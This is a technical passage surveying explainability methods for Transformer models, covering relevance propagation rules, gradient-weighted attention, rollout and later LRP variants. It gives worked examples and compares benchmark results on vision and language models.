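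The rule fails in a different way on the attention product, where it doubles the total relevance. In the earlier example with the dog, sofa and cat patches, the head's output for "cat" was 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If that output has relevance 1, the rule assigns the three attention weights −0.6/0.4, 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.4, or −1.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 1. But each term is a weight times a value, and the rule assigns the term's full relevance to both factors, so the three value entries receive the same amounts and the total rises from 1 to 2. Chefer and colleagues prove that this happens for any matrix product, so each attention product would double the total again.

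### The normalization

One normalization repairs both operations. Write $S$ for the total relevance that arrives at the operation, and $S_u$ and $S_v$ for the totals that the general rule assigns to the two inputs. The corrected relevance of $u_j$ is

$$\bar R(u_j)=R(u_j)\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the formula for $v$ is the same with the roles exchanged. The last factor rescales the scores of *u* so that they add up to $S$, and the middle factor reduces that total to the share that *u* has by absolute size. Together, the two inputs again receive exactly $S$, and neither receives a total below zero or above $S$.

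For the attention product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so the normalization halves every score. The weights in the example end up with −0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and so do the values. For the residual sum, take two entries with exponents 5 and 4 and a relevance of 1 each:

| | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 148.4 | 54.6 | −147.4 | −53.6 | 2 |
| After normalization | 0.735 | 0.270 | 0.730 | 0.265 | 2 |

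The scores no longer explode. The minus signs also disappear, because $S_v$ is negative and dividing by it reverses the sign of every score in *v*. The two branches almost cancel in the forward pass, yet each receives about half of the positive relevance. Normalization therefore keeps the scores stable and their total constant, but loses some information about which branch counteracted the other.

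### From relevance to a map

The method reads the relevance at the softmax of every block. This gives each head a matrix $R^{(b,h)}$ of the same size as its attention map, where *b* is the block and *h* the head. The remaining steps are those for gradient-weighted attention, with relevance in place of attention. Chefer and colleagues then add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar A^{(b)}_c=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(b,h)}\odot R^{(b,h)}\right)^{+}$$

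They multiply these matrices across blocks as rollout does, and the [CLS] row of the result is the map.

Relevance adds up to 1 in every layer, but this conservation does not carry over to the finished map, because multiplying by gradients, clipping and adding the identity all change the total. A patch's final score is useful for ranking patches, but it is no longer a share of the logit.

To see what $R$ contributes that the gradient does not, suppose the general rule were applied at every layer, without the restriction to positive products and without normalization. By the chain rule, the relevance of any activation would then be the activation times its gradient, divided by the logit. An attention weight would have relevance $A\,\nabla A/s_c$, which is the previous method's gradient-weighted attention scaled by $1/s_c$. Multiplying by the gradient a second time would give $A\,(\nabla A)^2/s_c$,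 which cannot be negative when the logit is positive.

The example for "cat" shows the effect. Here the restriction to positive products changes nothing, and normalization only halves the scores.

| Patch | Attention | Gradient | Relevance | Attention × gradient, clipped | Relevance × gradient, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sofa | 0.3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
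| Cat | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The cat patch now comes first because the gradient counts twice. However, the dog patch still gets a positive score even though it lowers the "cat" logit, because its relevance and gradient are both negative. The example is an extreme case, since the two signs may differ in ViT-Base, where each head's output has 64 coordinates and the restriction to positive products applies in all the linear layers between the head and the logit. Still, it shows that clipping this product filters out evidence against the class less reliably than clipping attention times gradient.

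### Results on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a pretrained ViT-Base with the perturbation and segmentation tests described earlier. Two of their baselines use relevance without gradients. LRP propagates relevance to the pixels under the standard rules, while partial LRP stops at the final block's attention map and uses the relevance there. In cells below with two numbers, the first is for maps of the predicted class and the second is for maps of the correct class.

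| Method | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM on heads | 34.06 / 33.56 | 41.52 / 42.02 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 / 41.93 | 43.49 / 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 / 19.64 | 50.49 / 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 / 16.04 | 54.16 / 55.04 | 61.95 |

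Transformer attribution is best on every measure, and it also led on film reviews with human rationales, but its margin varies. Compared with rollout, it gains 3.0 points on the positive test and 1.1 on the negative one. It gains 6.5 points in mIoU, but mIoU depends on the threshold applied to each map, which Chefer and colleagues set at the map's mean. On mAP, which needs no threshold, Transformer attribution scores 86.03 and rollout 84.76. Part of the mIoU gain may therefore come from how the scores spread around their mean rather than from a better ranking of pixels.

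In the two LRP rows, the scores for the predicted and correct classes are almost identical, even though propagation starts from the chosen class and relevance could in principle differ between classes. Transformer attribution improves when it explains the correct class instead of the predicted one, from 17.03 to 16.04 and from 54.16 to 55.04, because the gradient supplies class information.

The one-point change comes entirely from images that the model gets wrong, because the predicted and correct classes differ only on those images. The change on those images alone is therefore larger than one point. The model's accuracy on them starts at zero. When the map explains the wrong prediction, the positive test first removes the evidence for that prediction, and the model may then switch to the correct answer, which raises the AUC. When the map explains the correct class, the test first removes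 the evidence for the correct answer instead.

This is evidence of class-specificity, but of a limited kind. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiLRP* that nearly all errors on a related set of ImageNet pictures are confusions between two classes supported by the same object. Telling one breed of dog from another is a different task from separating a dog from a cat elsewhere in the picture. For the second task, Chefer and colleagues offer example images with two objects. Only their method and Grad-CAM produced different maps for the two classes, and they found Grad-CAM's maps unconvincing.

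They also ran the method without gradients, multiplying relevance by the attention map instead. Positive AUC rose to 18.23, negative AUC fell to 52.88 and mIoU fell to 59.88. This was slightly worse than plain rollout on negative AUC but still better on the other two measures. Two other variants each used a single block, and using the block nearest the output worked far better than using one near the input.

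### Replacing relevance with attention

The ablation shows what happens when the gradient goes and the relevance stays. A few months later, in the paper they presented at the ICCV conference in 2021, Chefer and colleagues tried the reverse. They kept the formula and replaced $R$ with $A$, which gives the gradient-weighted attention of the previous section. Cui and Fan call this method GAE. Because the rest of the calculation is the same on ViT-Base, the results of the two papers fit into one table for the predicted class:

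| What each head contributes | Positive AUC | Negative AUC |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ (rollout) | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| $A\odot R$ | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| $\nabla A\odot A$ (GAE) | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| $\nabla A\odot R$ (Transformer attribution) | 17.03 | 54.16 |

When the gradient is included, replacing attention with relevance improves the positive score by 0.29 and worsens the negative one by 0.45. The pattern is similar with maps for the correct class, where relevance is better on the positive test (16.04 against 16.72) and worse on the negative one (55.04 against 55.67). Without the gradient, relevance does help, at least on the positive test, which makes sense if it carries much of the same information as the gradient.

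Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP is unnecessary here, and they checked this on a second model. LXMERT answers questions about pictures, with one stream of tokens for the text and another for 36 regions of the image. On 10,000 questions, they ran their new method with attention and then with relevance in its place:

| Tokens removed | Test | With attention | With relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
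| Image | Positive AUC | 51.10 | 51.10 |
| Image | Negative AUC | 63.24 | 62.41 |
| Text | Positive AUC | 21.61 | 21.68 |
| Text | Negative AUC | 48.70 | 48.25 |

Using relevance never improves the results in this table, and the largest difference is 0.83 points. Results on VisualBERT, which processes text and image regions in a single stream, were also close. The evidence comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf, who proposed both methods and so had an interest in each, and it supports the same conclusion on all three models. For gradient-weighted maps under the 2021 rules, their conclusion seems right.

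Dropping relevance saves a lot of work. LRP needs a custom version of every layer in the network, including those unrelated to attention. GAE needs only hooks, short functions that save each attention map and its gradient during the ordinary forward and backward passes. The need for custom layers can also lead to silent errors. While building their own LRP method, Nishankar and colleagues found that a single normalization layer without its special rule can make the relevance of every token sum to zero. The program reports no error when this happens, so they added a check for it.

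### Co-attention and encoder-decoder models

The simpler formula also made it easier to leave the plain classifier behind. In co-attention, one stream of tokens draws information from another, so the attention map is no longer square and one cannot add an identity matrix to it. Chefer and colleagues handle this by keeping a separate matrix for each pair of streams. For text *t* and image *i*, $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices, because every token at first contains only itself. $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start as zeros, because neither stream has yet seen the other. (These matrices accumulate the map and have nothing to do with LRP, despite the letter.)

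The calculation then goes through the attention layers from input to output. When stream *s* attends to itself with gradient-weighted attention $\bar A$, the updates are

$$R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{ss},\qquad R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+\bar A R^{sq}$$

The second update is there because tokens of *s* may already contain information from the other stream *q*, and self-attention mixes that information too. A plain ViT has one stream and needs only the first update, which amounts to multiplying by $I+\bar A$ at each block. When *s* attends to *q*, the updates become

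$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\tilde R^{ss})^\top\bar A\,\tilde R^{qq},\qquad R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{qs}$$

The tilde marks a further normalization. Gradients make the entries of $\bar A$ small, so the relevance a token gathers from other tokens would be small compared with the 1 that the identity matrix gives to the token itself. Chefer and colleagues therefore subtract the identity, scale each row of the result to sum to 1, and add the identity back. For a prediction based on the text stream's [CLS] token, the [CLS] row of $R^{tt}$ contains the relevance scores for the words, and the [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$ contains those for the image regions.

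An encoder-decoder model needs fewer matrices, because its decoder attends to the encoder but not vice versa. Chefer and colleagues tested their method on DETR, an object detector whose decoder has one token for each object it might find. Each token's row shows which parts of the image support that detection. They turned these rows into object masks for 5,000 photographs and compared them with masks drawn by people. Average precision was 13.1 for their method, 7.2 for Transformer attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout.

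The absolute numbers are low even though the test was lenient: it required an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and reported no results for small objects. Low scores are expected, because DETR was trained to predict boxes, without masks. The comparison with Transformer attribution also provides little evidence about relevance. That method had no rule for co-attention, so its DETR version used only the last attention map, and the gain comes mainly from following information through the other layers. Average precision fell from 13.1 to 0.1 when the "$R^{ss}+$" and "$R^{sq}+$" were removed from the updates, so that each step kept only the newly mixed part.

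### The two methods as baselines in 2025 and 2026

All of these results date from 2021, and both methods now serve mainly as baselines, under several names. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares the maps of three kinds of vision model with human gaze, calls the relevance version "TransLRP", while *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) calls it "C-LRP". *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes a "gradient-weighted attention rollout" in a test on a single picture of a dog and a cat.

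Papers can differ in the formula they use as well as the name. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses GAE as a baseline, under the name "CheferCAM", for models that write text about an image, and computes one map for each word piece the model generates. Its formula adds up the heads and then removes negative values, whereas the original removes them in each head before combining the heads. The example with two heads showed that this order can change which patch ranks highest, so a result against "CheferCAM" may not hold for the original.

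The relevance version, from 2021, still does fairly well on localization compared with newer methods. Wróbel and colleagues measured how much of each map's total score falls inside the box around the object. On ViT-Base, the relevance version scored 80.82%, ahead of their own method, DAVE, at 78.60% and AttnLRP, a 2024 method with newer propagation rules, at 60.75%. It also beat AttnLRP on the three other models, although DAVE came first on those. On their second localization measure, DAVE led on all four models, by up to 11.9 points over the best competitor.

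In a pointing game run by Nishankar and colleagues, an attention-gradient baseline scored 0.74 on ViT-Base and 0.86 on DeiT, a ViT with a different training recipe. Rollout scored 0.64 and 0.48 respectively. Nishankar and colleagues used only 100 images per model, and they warn that a fixed blob at the centre of the image scores extremely well on this test because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central.

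The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues also shows that both 2021 methods work only on some architectures. Many newer vision models, such as Swin, restrict attention to small windows or merge patches between stages, and some have no softmax attention. These models lack an image-wide attention map with a [CLS] row, so the researchers list rollout and the attention-gradient baseline as undefined for all six they tested.

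Some recent comparisons leave out both methods by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 others, including rollout and AttnLRP. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the positive and negative perturbation tests but compares its own method mainly with methods published after those two. Its scores are averages over three ways of blanking out pixels, so they can't be compared with the 2021 scores of 17.03 and 17.32.

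Chefer and Wolf have since returned to LRP, co-writing *Revisiting LRP* with Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025). They call Transformer attribution a hybrid of LRP and attention maps and regard LRP-based methods as the state of the art. The paper uses AttnLRP as its main baseline and adds rules for the relevance of a token's position, which earlier LRP methods for Transformers ignored. This is consistent with the 2021 finding by Chefer and colleagues that relevance adds little to a map that already uses attention gradients, because that finding applied to the propagation rules they had at the time. AttnLRP and its successors change those rules and propagate relevance all the way to the input, without multiplying it by attention gradients.

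## Changing the backward pass: later rules for softmax, normalization and attention products

Gradient-weighted attention stops at the attention maps, so it needs a further rule, such as rollout, to assign scores to the patches. Another approach propagates relevance back to the input vectors and computes each patch's score there. Its simplest version is gradient × input, which multiplies each number in a token's starting vector by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that number, then adds up the products. These scores sum exactly to the logit in a network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases, but softmax, normalization and attention products break this equality in a Transformer.

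### Where gradient × input loses count

Suppose [CLS] attends to a dog patch and a cat patch in one attention head. The match scores are 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the patches' values are 4 and −4, the head's output is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. If this output is the quantity to explain, the explanation's scores should add up to 2.

The attention-value product doubles the total, as it did under the 2021 relevance rules. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gives the same two numbers, so the total is 4.

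Softmax then changes the weights' half of that total from 2 to 1.65. The gradient for the dog's match score is 0.75 × (4 − 2) = 1.5, and multiplying it by the score gives 1.65. The cat's match score is 0, so its relevance is also 0. Each match score is the product of a query and a key, which doubles the 1.65 to 3.30. The values, queries and keys together end up with 5.30 instead of 2. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that for centred inputs the surplus depends on the covariance between match scores and values. Some heads therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

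Layer normalization causes the largest loss of total relevance. Suppose the head's output of 2 enters it together with two other coordinates, 0 and 1, and the first normalized coordinate, 1.22, is the logit. Gradient × input assigns 0.41, 0 and −0.41, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for any input because it measures how the output responds when all the coordinates are scaled together, and such scaling also scales the standard deviation that divides them, leaving the output unchanged. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the sum from being exactly zero. With a variance of 1 and a constant of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance remains.

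### Holding attention and normalization fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then behaves like a linear layer that happens to have different weights for each input, and the ordinary LRP rule for linear layers applies:

$$R(v_j)=\sum_i\frac{A_{ij}v_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}v_k}\,R(o_i)$$

In the example, the dog patch gets 3 and the cat patch −1, which add up to 2. The three coordinates that enter the normalization get 1.63, 0 and −0.41, which add up to 1.22. Both steps conserve relevance, and only the biases elsewhere in the network still absorb some of it.

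The method, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), is also easy to program. It blocks gradients through the attention weights and the normalization factor, then computes gradient × input as usual. This avoids much of the custom code that the 2021 relevance method needed. However, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation covers what the model used from each token but not why it attended to that token.

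To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started from an empty input, restored words or graph nodes from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher is better. GAE is gradient-weighted attention combined over all blocks, and the last three rows add the new rules to gradient × input:

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweet sentiment | BACE (molecules) | MNIST (digits) |
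|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | .872 | .821 | .611 | .675 | .426 |
| Gradient × input | .920 | .847 | .651 | .646 | .942 |
| Attention fixed | .911 | .855 | .668 | .645 | .942 |
| Normalization fixed | .935 | .907 | .710 | .702 | .947 |
| Both fixed | .939 | .908 | .713 | .707 | .948 |

The full method beat GAE on all nine datasets tested, by .03 to .10 on eight of them and by .52 on MNIST, where a graph Transformer classifies digits from irregular image regions. GAE did far worse on MNIST than raw attention (.862), so the .52 gap reflects a failure of GAE on that model more than a typical gain. Nearly all of the improvement over plain gradient × input comes from the normalization rule.

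The 2022 rules lose their advantage over gradient-weighted attention on ViTs, and none of these models is a ViT that classifies photographs. On ViT-B-16 and ImageNet, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 2.53 for the 2022 rules and 2.60 for gradient-weighted rollout. The score is the area between two perturbation curves, one removing the least relevant patches first and the other the most relevant first.

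### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that fixing the attention weights leaves out part of the model's reasoning. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each attention-value product in half, between the weight and the value. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the match scores $m_j$:

$$R(m_j)=m_j\Big(R(A_j)-A_j\sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

AttnLRP then splits the relevance equally again, this time between queries and keys. It keeps the 2022 treatment of layer normalization and adds a derivation for it.

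In the example, the values receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. The softmax receives a total of 1 from the weights and passes on 0.82, all of it to the dog's match score. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.18 to a hidden bias. They argue that some of softmax's output cannot be attributed to any input, because softmax produces equal positive weights even when every match score is zero. Under these rules, products conserve relevance, but softmax does so only if one counts the bias. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the softmax rule is gradient × input for that layer.

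Forcing the softmax to conserve all relevance can badly distort the scores. When Achtibat and colleagues explained one answer about an Everest expedition, two rules that do this produced relevance scores with magnitudes up to 10¹⁵, while scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

The gains over gradient-weighted rollout are large for images and smaller for text (higher is better, and the columns have different scales):

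| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP (with γ-rule on ViT) | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The results in the ViT column give little support for the softmax rule. Achtibat and colleagues found that relevance in ViTs is noisy, so for these models they use the γ-rule in linear layers, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. That change alone raises CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. Sending relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13, and the γ setting needs tuning. On LLaMa, where neither method uses the γ-rule, the gain does come from the new attention rules.

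Other tests give mixed results on which treatment of attention is better. Arras and colleagues used 29,000 sentences in which a language model must choose a singular or plural verb, and checked how high each method ranks the verb's subject. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first, was .705 for AttnLRP and .637 for CP-LRP on BERT-base, and .814 and .533 on Llama-3.2-1B. On GPT-2 small, CP-LRP scored higher, at .706 to AttnLRP's .634, which they could not explain. They did not test gradient-weighted attention. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies LRP to models of gene activity, also found no single best rule, and uses the 2022 attention rule for only one of its three models.

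### Repairing the gradient itself

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) attributes the same problem to a fault in the gradient, which affects any method that uses gradients. It prunes or scales some of the gradient's backward paths without changing the model's predictions. For attention and layer normalization, the pruning amounts to the 2022 rules. LibraGrad also treats the curved part of activation functions such as GELU as a constant, and where a network multiplies two learned branches together, it halves the gradient to each. With these changes, gradient × input plus the matching terms for all the biases adds up exactly to the logit. The measured error was 0.0 on seven large vision models.

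Mehri and colleagues could then add the repair to existing methods, including gradient-weighted attention. One test removes the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 ImageNet images first and gives a higher score the faster accuracy falls. The other compares the maps with object masks on 5,000 images. Gradient-weighted attention needs a [CLS] token, which one of the seven models lacks, so the averages below cover the other six:

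| Method | Deletion, original | Deletion, repaired | Segmentation, original | Segmentation, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| Gradient × input | 29.1 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 57.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.1 | 62.6 | 44.4 | 70.6 |

Repaired gradient × input, which takes its scores only at the input, still trails ordinary gradient-weighted attention on deletion on average. The large gain comes from FullGrad+, which computes gradient × input at every layer, adds the bias terms, and sums the maps. Exact conservation therefore isn't enough to produce the best ranking of patches. Results also differ widely between models. On ViT-L, gradient-weighted attention beats repaired gradient × input on deletion by 51.8 to 40.5, but on EVA2-S it loses by 40.7 to 64.1.

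In an ablation on EVA2-S, the normalization repair mattered most, as in the 2022 results. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 on deletion with all repairs, 49.9 without the normalization repair, 65.2 without the attention repair, and 71.6 without the activation repair. Leaving out both the normalization and attention repairs gave 61.2, so repairing attention lowered the score when normalization was not also repaired.

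On ViT-B and ImageNet, Mehri and colleagues scored AttnLRP at 38.5 and gradient-weighted attention at 58.2, whereas AttnLRP easily beat it in the AttnLRP paper. The two papers use different measures, and the γ-rule more than doubled one method's score, so differences in setup may explain much of the conflict. Until someone reproduces both results with the same code, neither safely supports the claim that AttnLRP beats gradient-weighted attention on ViTs.

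### Relevance for position

Bakish and colleagues extend AttnLRP with rules for position. In a ViT, these rules divide the relevance of each coordinate of a patch's starting vector between the patch vector and the position vector, in proportion to their sizes. Many language models instead rotate the queries and keys in every block by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the method collects relevance for the rotation in each block, which requires a rule like AttnLRP's that passes relevance to the queries and keys.

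They prove that conservation fails if the position vectors are ignored, and that it holds for rotated queries and keys once position has its own share of the relevance. However, they compute each token's final score by adding only the positive parts of its content and position relevance, so the final map no longer sums to the logit.

The only outside baseline is AttnLRP, so the results don't include a comparison with gradient-weighted attention. For DeiT-Base on ImageNet, with maps for the predicted class, negative perturbation AUC improved from 52.2 to 55.0 and positive AUC improved from 10.8 to 9.9. But across three model sizes and two choices of class, positive AUC got worse in three of six cases. For LLaMa 2-7b on IMDB, the area under the activation curve rose from .779 to .796. Position relevance alone reached .771, close to AttnLRP's .779, which suggests that the two signals overlap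 heavily on this task.

### The leave-one-out objection

Leave-one-out measures a word's contribution directly, by removing the word and seeing how far the logit falls, but it needs a separate run of the model for every word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines how well LRP approximates leave-one-out and reports two problems with AttnLRP.

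First, AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. Consider the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting relevance in half at each step gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Yet the function is the same, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. You et al. also trained attention models without softmax on handwritten digits, where the order of the matrix products doesn't affect the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1, and neither set correlated much with leave-one-out scores, with both correlations close to zero. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn that custom LRP rules can break this kind of invariance. In a standard Transformer, softmax sits between the two products, so a programmer can't reorder them this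 way, and the practical effect is unclear.

The second problem concerns softmax itself. On BERT-base, You and colleagues masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores. They also removed tokens in both orders and took the difference between the two results, where a larger difference is better:

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, difference | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, difference |
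|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Holding attention fixed more than doubles the correlation on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDB. When You et al. switched single blocks from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's, the correlation on SST improved most for blocks around 6 and 10 of the 12. They also switched blocks cumulatively from the input onward, and the correlation began to rise steeply at block 6. They suggest two causes. The softmax rule may still give relevance to tokens that contribute nothing when a head spreads its attention evenly by default. Also, when match scores are large but similar, the gradient at the current point is a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole token.

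Low agreement with leave-one-out is weaker evidence of a bad explanation than it first appears, because leave-one-out itself does worse than both LRP methods on the removal test (last row of the table), by a wide margin on IMDB. This is probably because long reviews are repetitive, so removing one word changes little if another conveys the same thing. The experiments also cover only one full Transformer, and on that model AttnLRP was better than CP-LRP at finding the verb's subject.

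No one seems to have replied directly to You and colleagues. Vision methods still differ on whether to hold attention fixed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE among the methods that do, while the position rules build on AttnLRP, which does not.

### No layer left to choose

A full backward pass goes through every block, so the scores at the input already include each block's effect. Someone who wants one map of the input and can modify the model's code therefore doesn't have to choose between the final block and the early ones, or use rollout to combine them.

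However, these methods don't show which blocks matter. Where conservation holds, every layer has the same total relevance, so the totals can't distinguish one block from another. These methods can also still require choices about layers. FullGrad+ does best when it adds maps from all layers with equal weight, and experiments by You and colleagues suggest that different blocks may need different rules. Gradient-weighted attention produces a separate map for each block, so researchers can test what the final block can explain alone.

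## Reading one block alone: final against early

The usual evidence that the final block is the most informative comes from an ablation by Chefer and colleagues. They applied Transformer attribution (relevance times gradient) to a single block of ViT-Base instead of all 12. One variant used the final block and the other used the second block from the input. The table compares them with the full method and with three other maps that use only the final block:

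| Map | Blocks | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC (higher is better) | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance × gradient | all | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 | 86.03 |
| Relevance × gradient | final | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 | 85.25 |
| Relevance × gradient | second from input | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 | 73.63 |
| Relevance alone (partial LRP) | final | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 | 84.67 |
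| Raw attention | final | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 | 80.24 |
| Grad-CAM on heads | final | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 | 71.60 |

A random ranking of the pixels would score about the same on the positive and negative tests, so the gap between the two AUCs measures how much useful information a map's ranking contains. The gap is 37.1 points with all blocks, 34.4 points (about 93% of the full method's gap) with the final block alone, and 10.1 points with the early block alone.

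The method used to read a block matters at least as much as the choice of block. Among maps from the final block, positive AUC ranges from 18.01 to 34.06, a wider spread than the difference between the final and early blocks under the same method. Grad-CAM on the final block has a smaller gap (7.5 points) than relevance times gradient on the early block. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of their method's advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients, and the table supports this. Raw attention does much worse from the same block. *SkipPLUS* (2024) says one reason others had come to doubt raw attention as a map is that self-attention is only a small part of a Transformer block.

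In their ablation, Chefer and colleagues count blocks from the output, so block 1 is the final block and block *B* − 1 is the second from the input. Readers who assume the more common numbering, which starts at the input, could mistakenly think the results favour the early block.

The ablation also covers only two of the 12 blocks in one model, so it can't show where in the network the maps become useful. It uses only ImageNet pictures. Chefer and colleagues tested the full method on film reviews as well, but did not repeat the ablation there.

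### What the [CLS] row leaves out

Both single-block maps use only the [CLS] row. This loses nothing in the final block, where every other row has a zero gradient. In an early block, the other rows can also affect the logit, so leaving them out can lose relevant information. With 197 tokens, the [CLS] row has 197 entries and the other rows have 38,612. These other rows describe how patches exchange information with each other, for example when a patch showing an ear draws on a neighbouring patch showing an eye.

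The two-block example from the first section shows that the early block's [CLS] row can be misleading. That row gives 0.2 to the dog patch and 0.6 to the cat patch, while rollout over both blocks gives them 0.25 and 0.34. Only 0.06 of the dog patch's 0.25 goes through the early [CLS] row. The other 0.19 stays at the patch positions until [CLS] attends to them in the final block.

Real ViTs seem to work similarly. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares the size of each block's update with the size of the vector it adds to. The [CLS] vector hardly changes in the first few blocks and changes rapidly in later ones, while patch vectors do the reverse.

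Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, went further and kept [CLS] away from the image until the final block. In the first 11 blocks of a ViT-B/16, they let patches attend only to other patches. They then inserted a [CLS] vector computed without any image, so it was the same for every picture. The model still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. In this altered model, an early [CLS] row contains no information about the picture, even though the early blocks must do most of the processing needed to recognize it. The loss of 5.6 points suggests that the ordinary model does benefit from early exchanges with [CLS].

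The 2021 ablation therefore shows that an early [CLS] row makes a poor map, but not that early blocks matter little to the prediction. A fairer map from one early block would sum the gradient-weighted products over all rows, as Grad-SAM does when it combines blocks, or follow the patch rows through the later blocks to [CLS].

Ghiasi and colleagues also help explain why the final block does so well. They found that patch vectors keep their spatial information until the final block, which spreads information across all positions much as averaging would. Without retraining, the classification head reaches 75.75% accuracy on average when given a single patch vector from that block's output instead of [CLS]. The final attention map, however, applies to the vectors that enter the block, which still mostly describe their own part of the image.

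### Classifiers that average their patches

Some classifiers have no [CLS] token and feed the average of all final patch vectors to the head. Every row of the final attention map can then affect the logit, so no single row gives the explanation. The natural replacement is to add the products over rows:

$$r_j=\sum_i A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}}=\sum_i g_i\cdot(A_{ij}v_j)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output at token *i*, and the sum is the first-order effect on the logit of everything patch *j* contributes through the head.

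*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without gradients for Swin and PVT, two models that average their patches. It averages attention over all rows and heads to show how much attention each token receives. This gives every row the same weight, although some patches' final vectors may contribute far more to the class than others.

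The residual connection also matters more in models that average the patch vectors. In a [CLS] model, the final block's residual connection passes on only what [CLS] has already collected. With averaging, it carries each patch's own vector to the average without using attention. A patch could therefore support the class strongly and still score low on a map of the final attention products.

### CDAM, a method for the final block

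Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, designed CDAM, a method that uses only the final block. They say it explains the classification head and the last block, and may not explain the whole network. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2025), in *LeGrad*, instead take the attention gradient in every block and combine the results.

CDAM is gradient × input, applied to the vectors that enter the final attention step. If $T_j$ is the vector of token *j* at that point, after layer normalization, its score for class *c* is

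$$S_{j,c}=\sum_k T_{jk}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial T_{jk}}$$

Brocki and colleagues got far better results with the normalized vectors than with the ones before normalization.

A patch vector can affect the logit here in two ways, by supplying a value and by supplying a key that sets how much attention it gets. With one head and no biases, the score is

$$S_{j,c}=A_j\nabla A_j+m_jA_j\Big(\nabla A_j-\sum_k A_k\nabla A_k\Big)$$

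where $m_j$ is the match score that enters the softmax. The first term is gradient-weighted attention with its sign, and the second is the match score times its own gradient.

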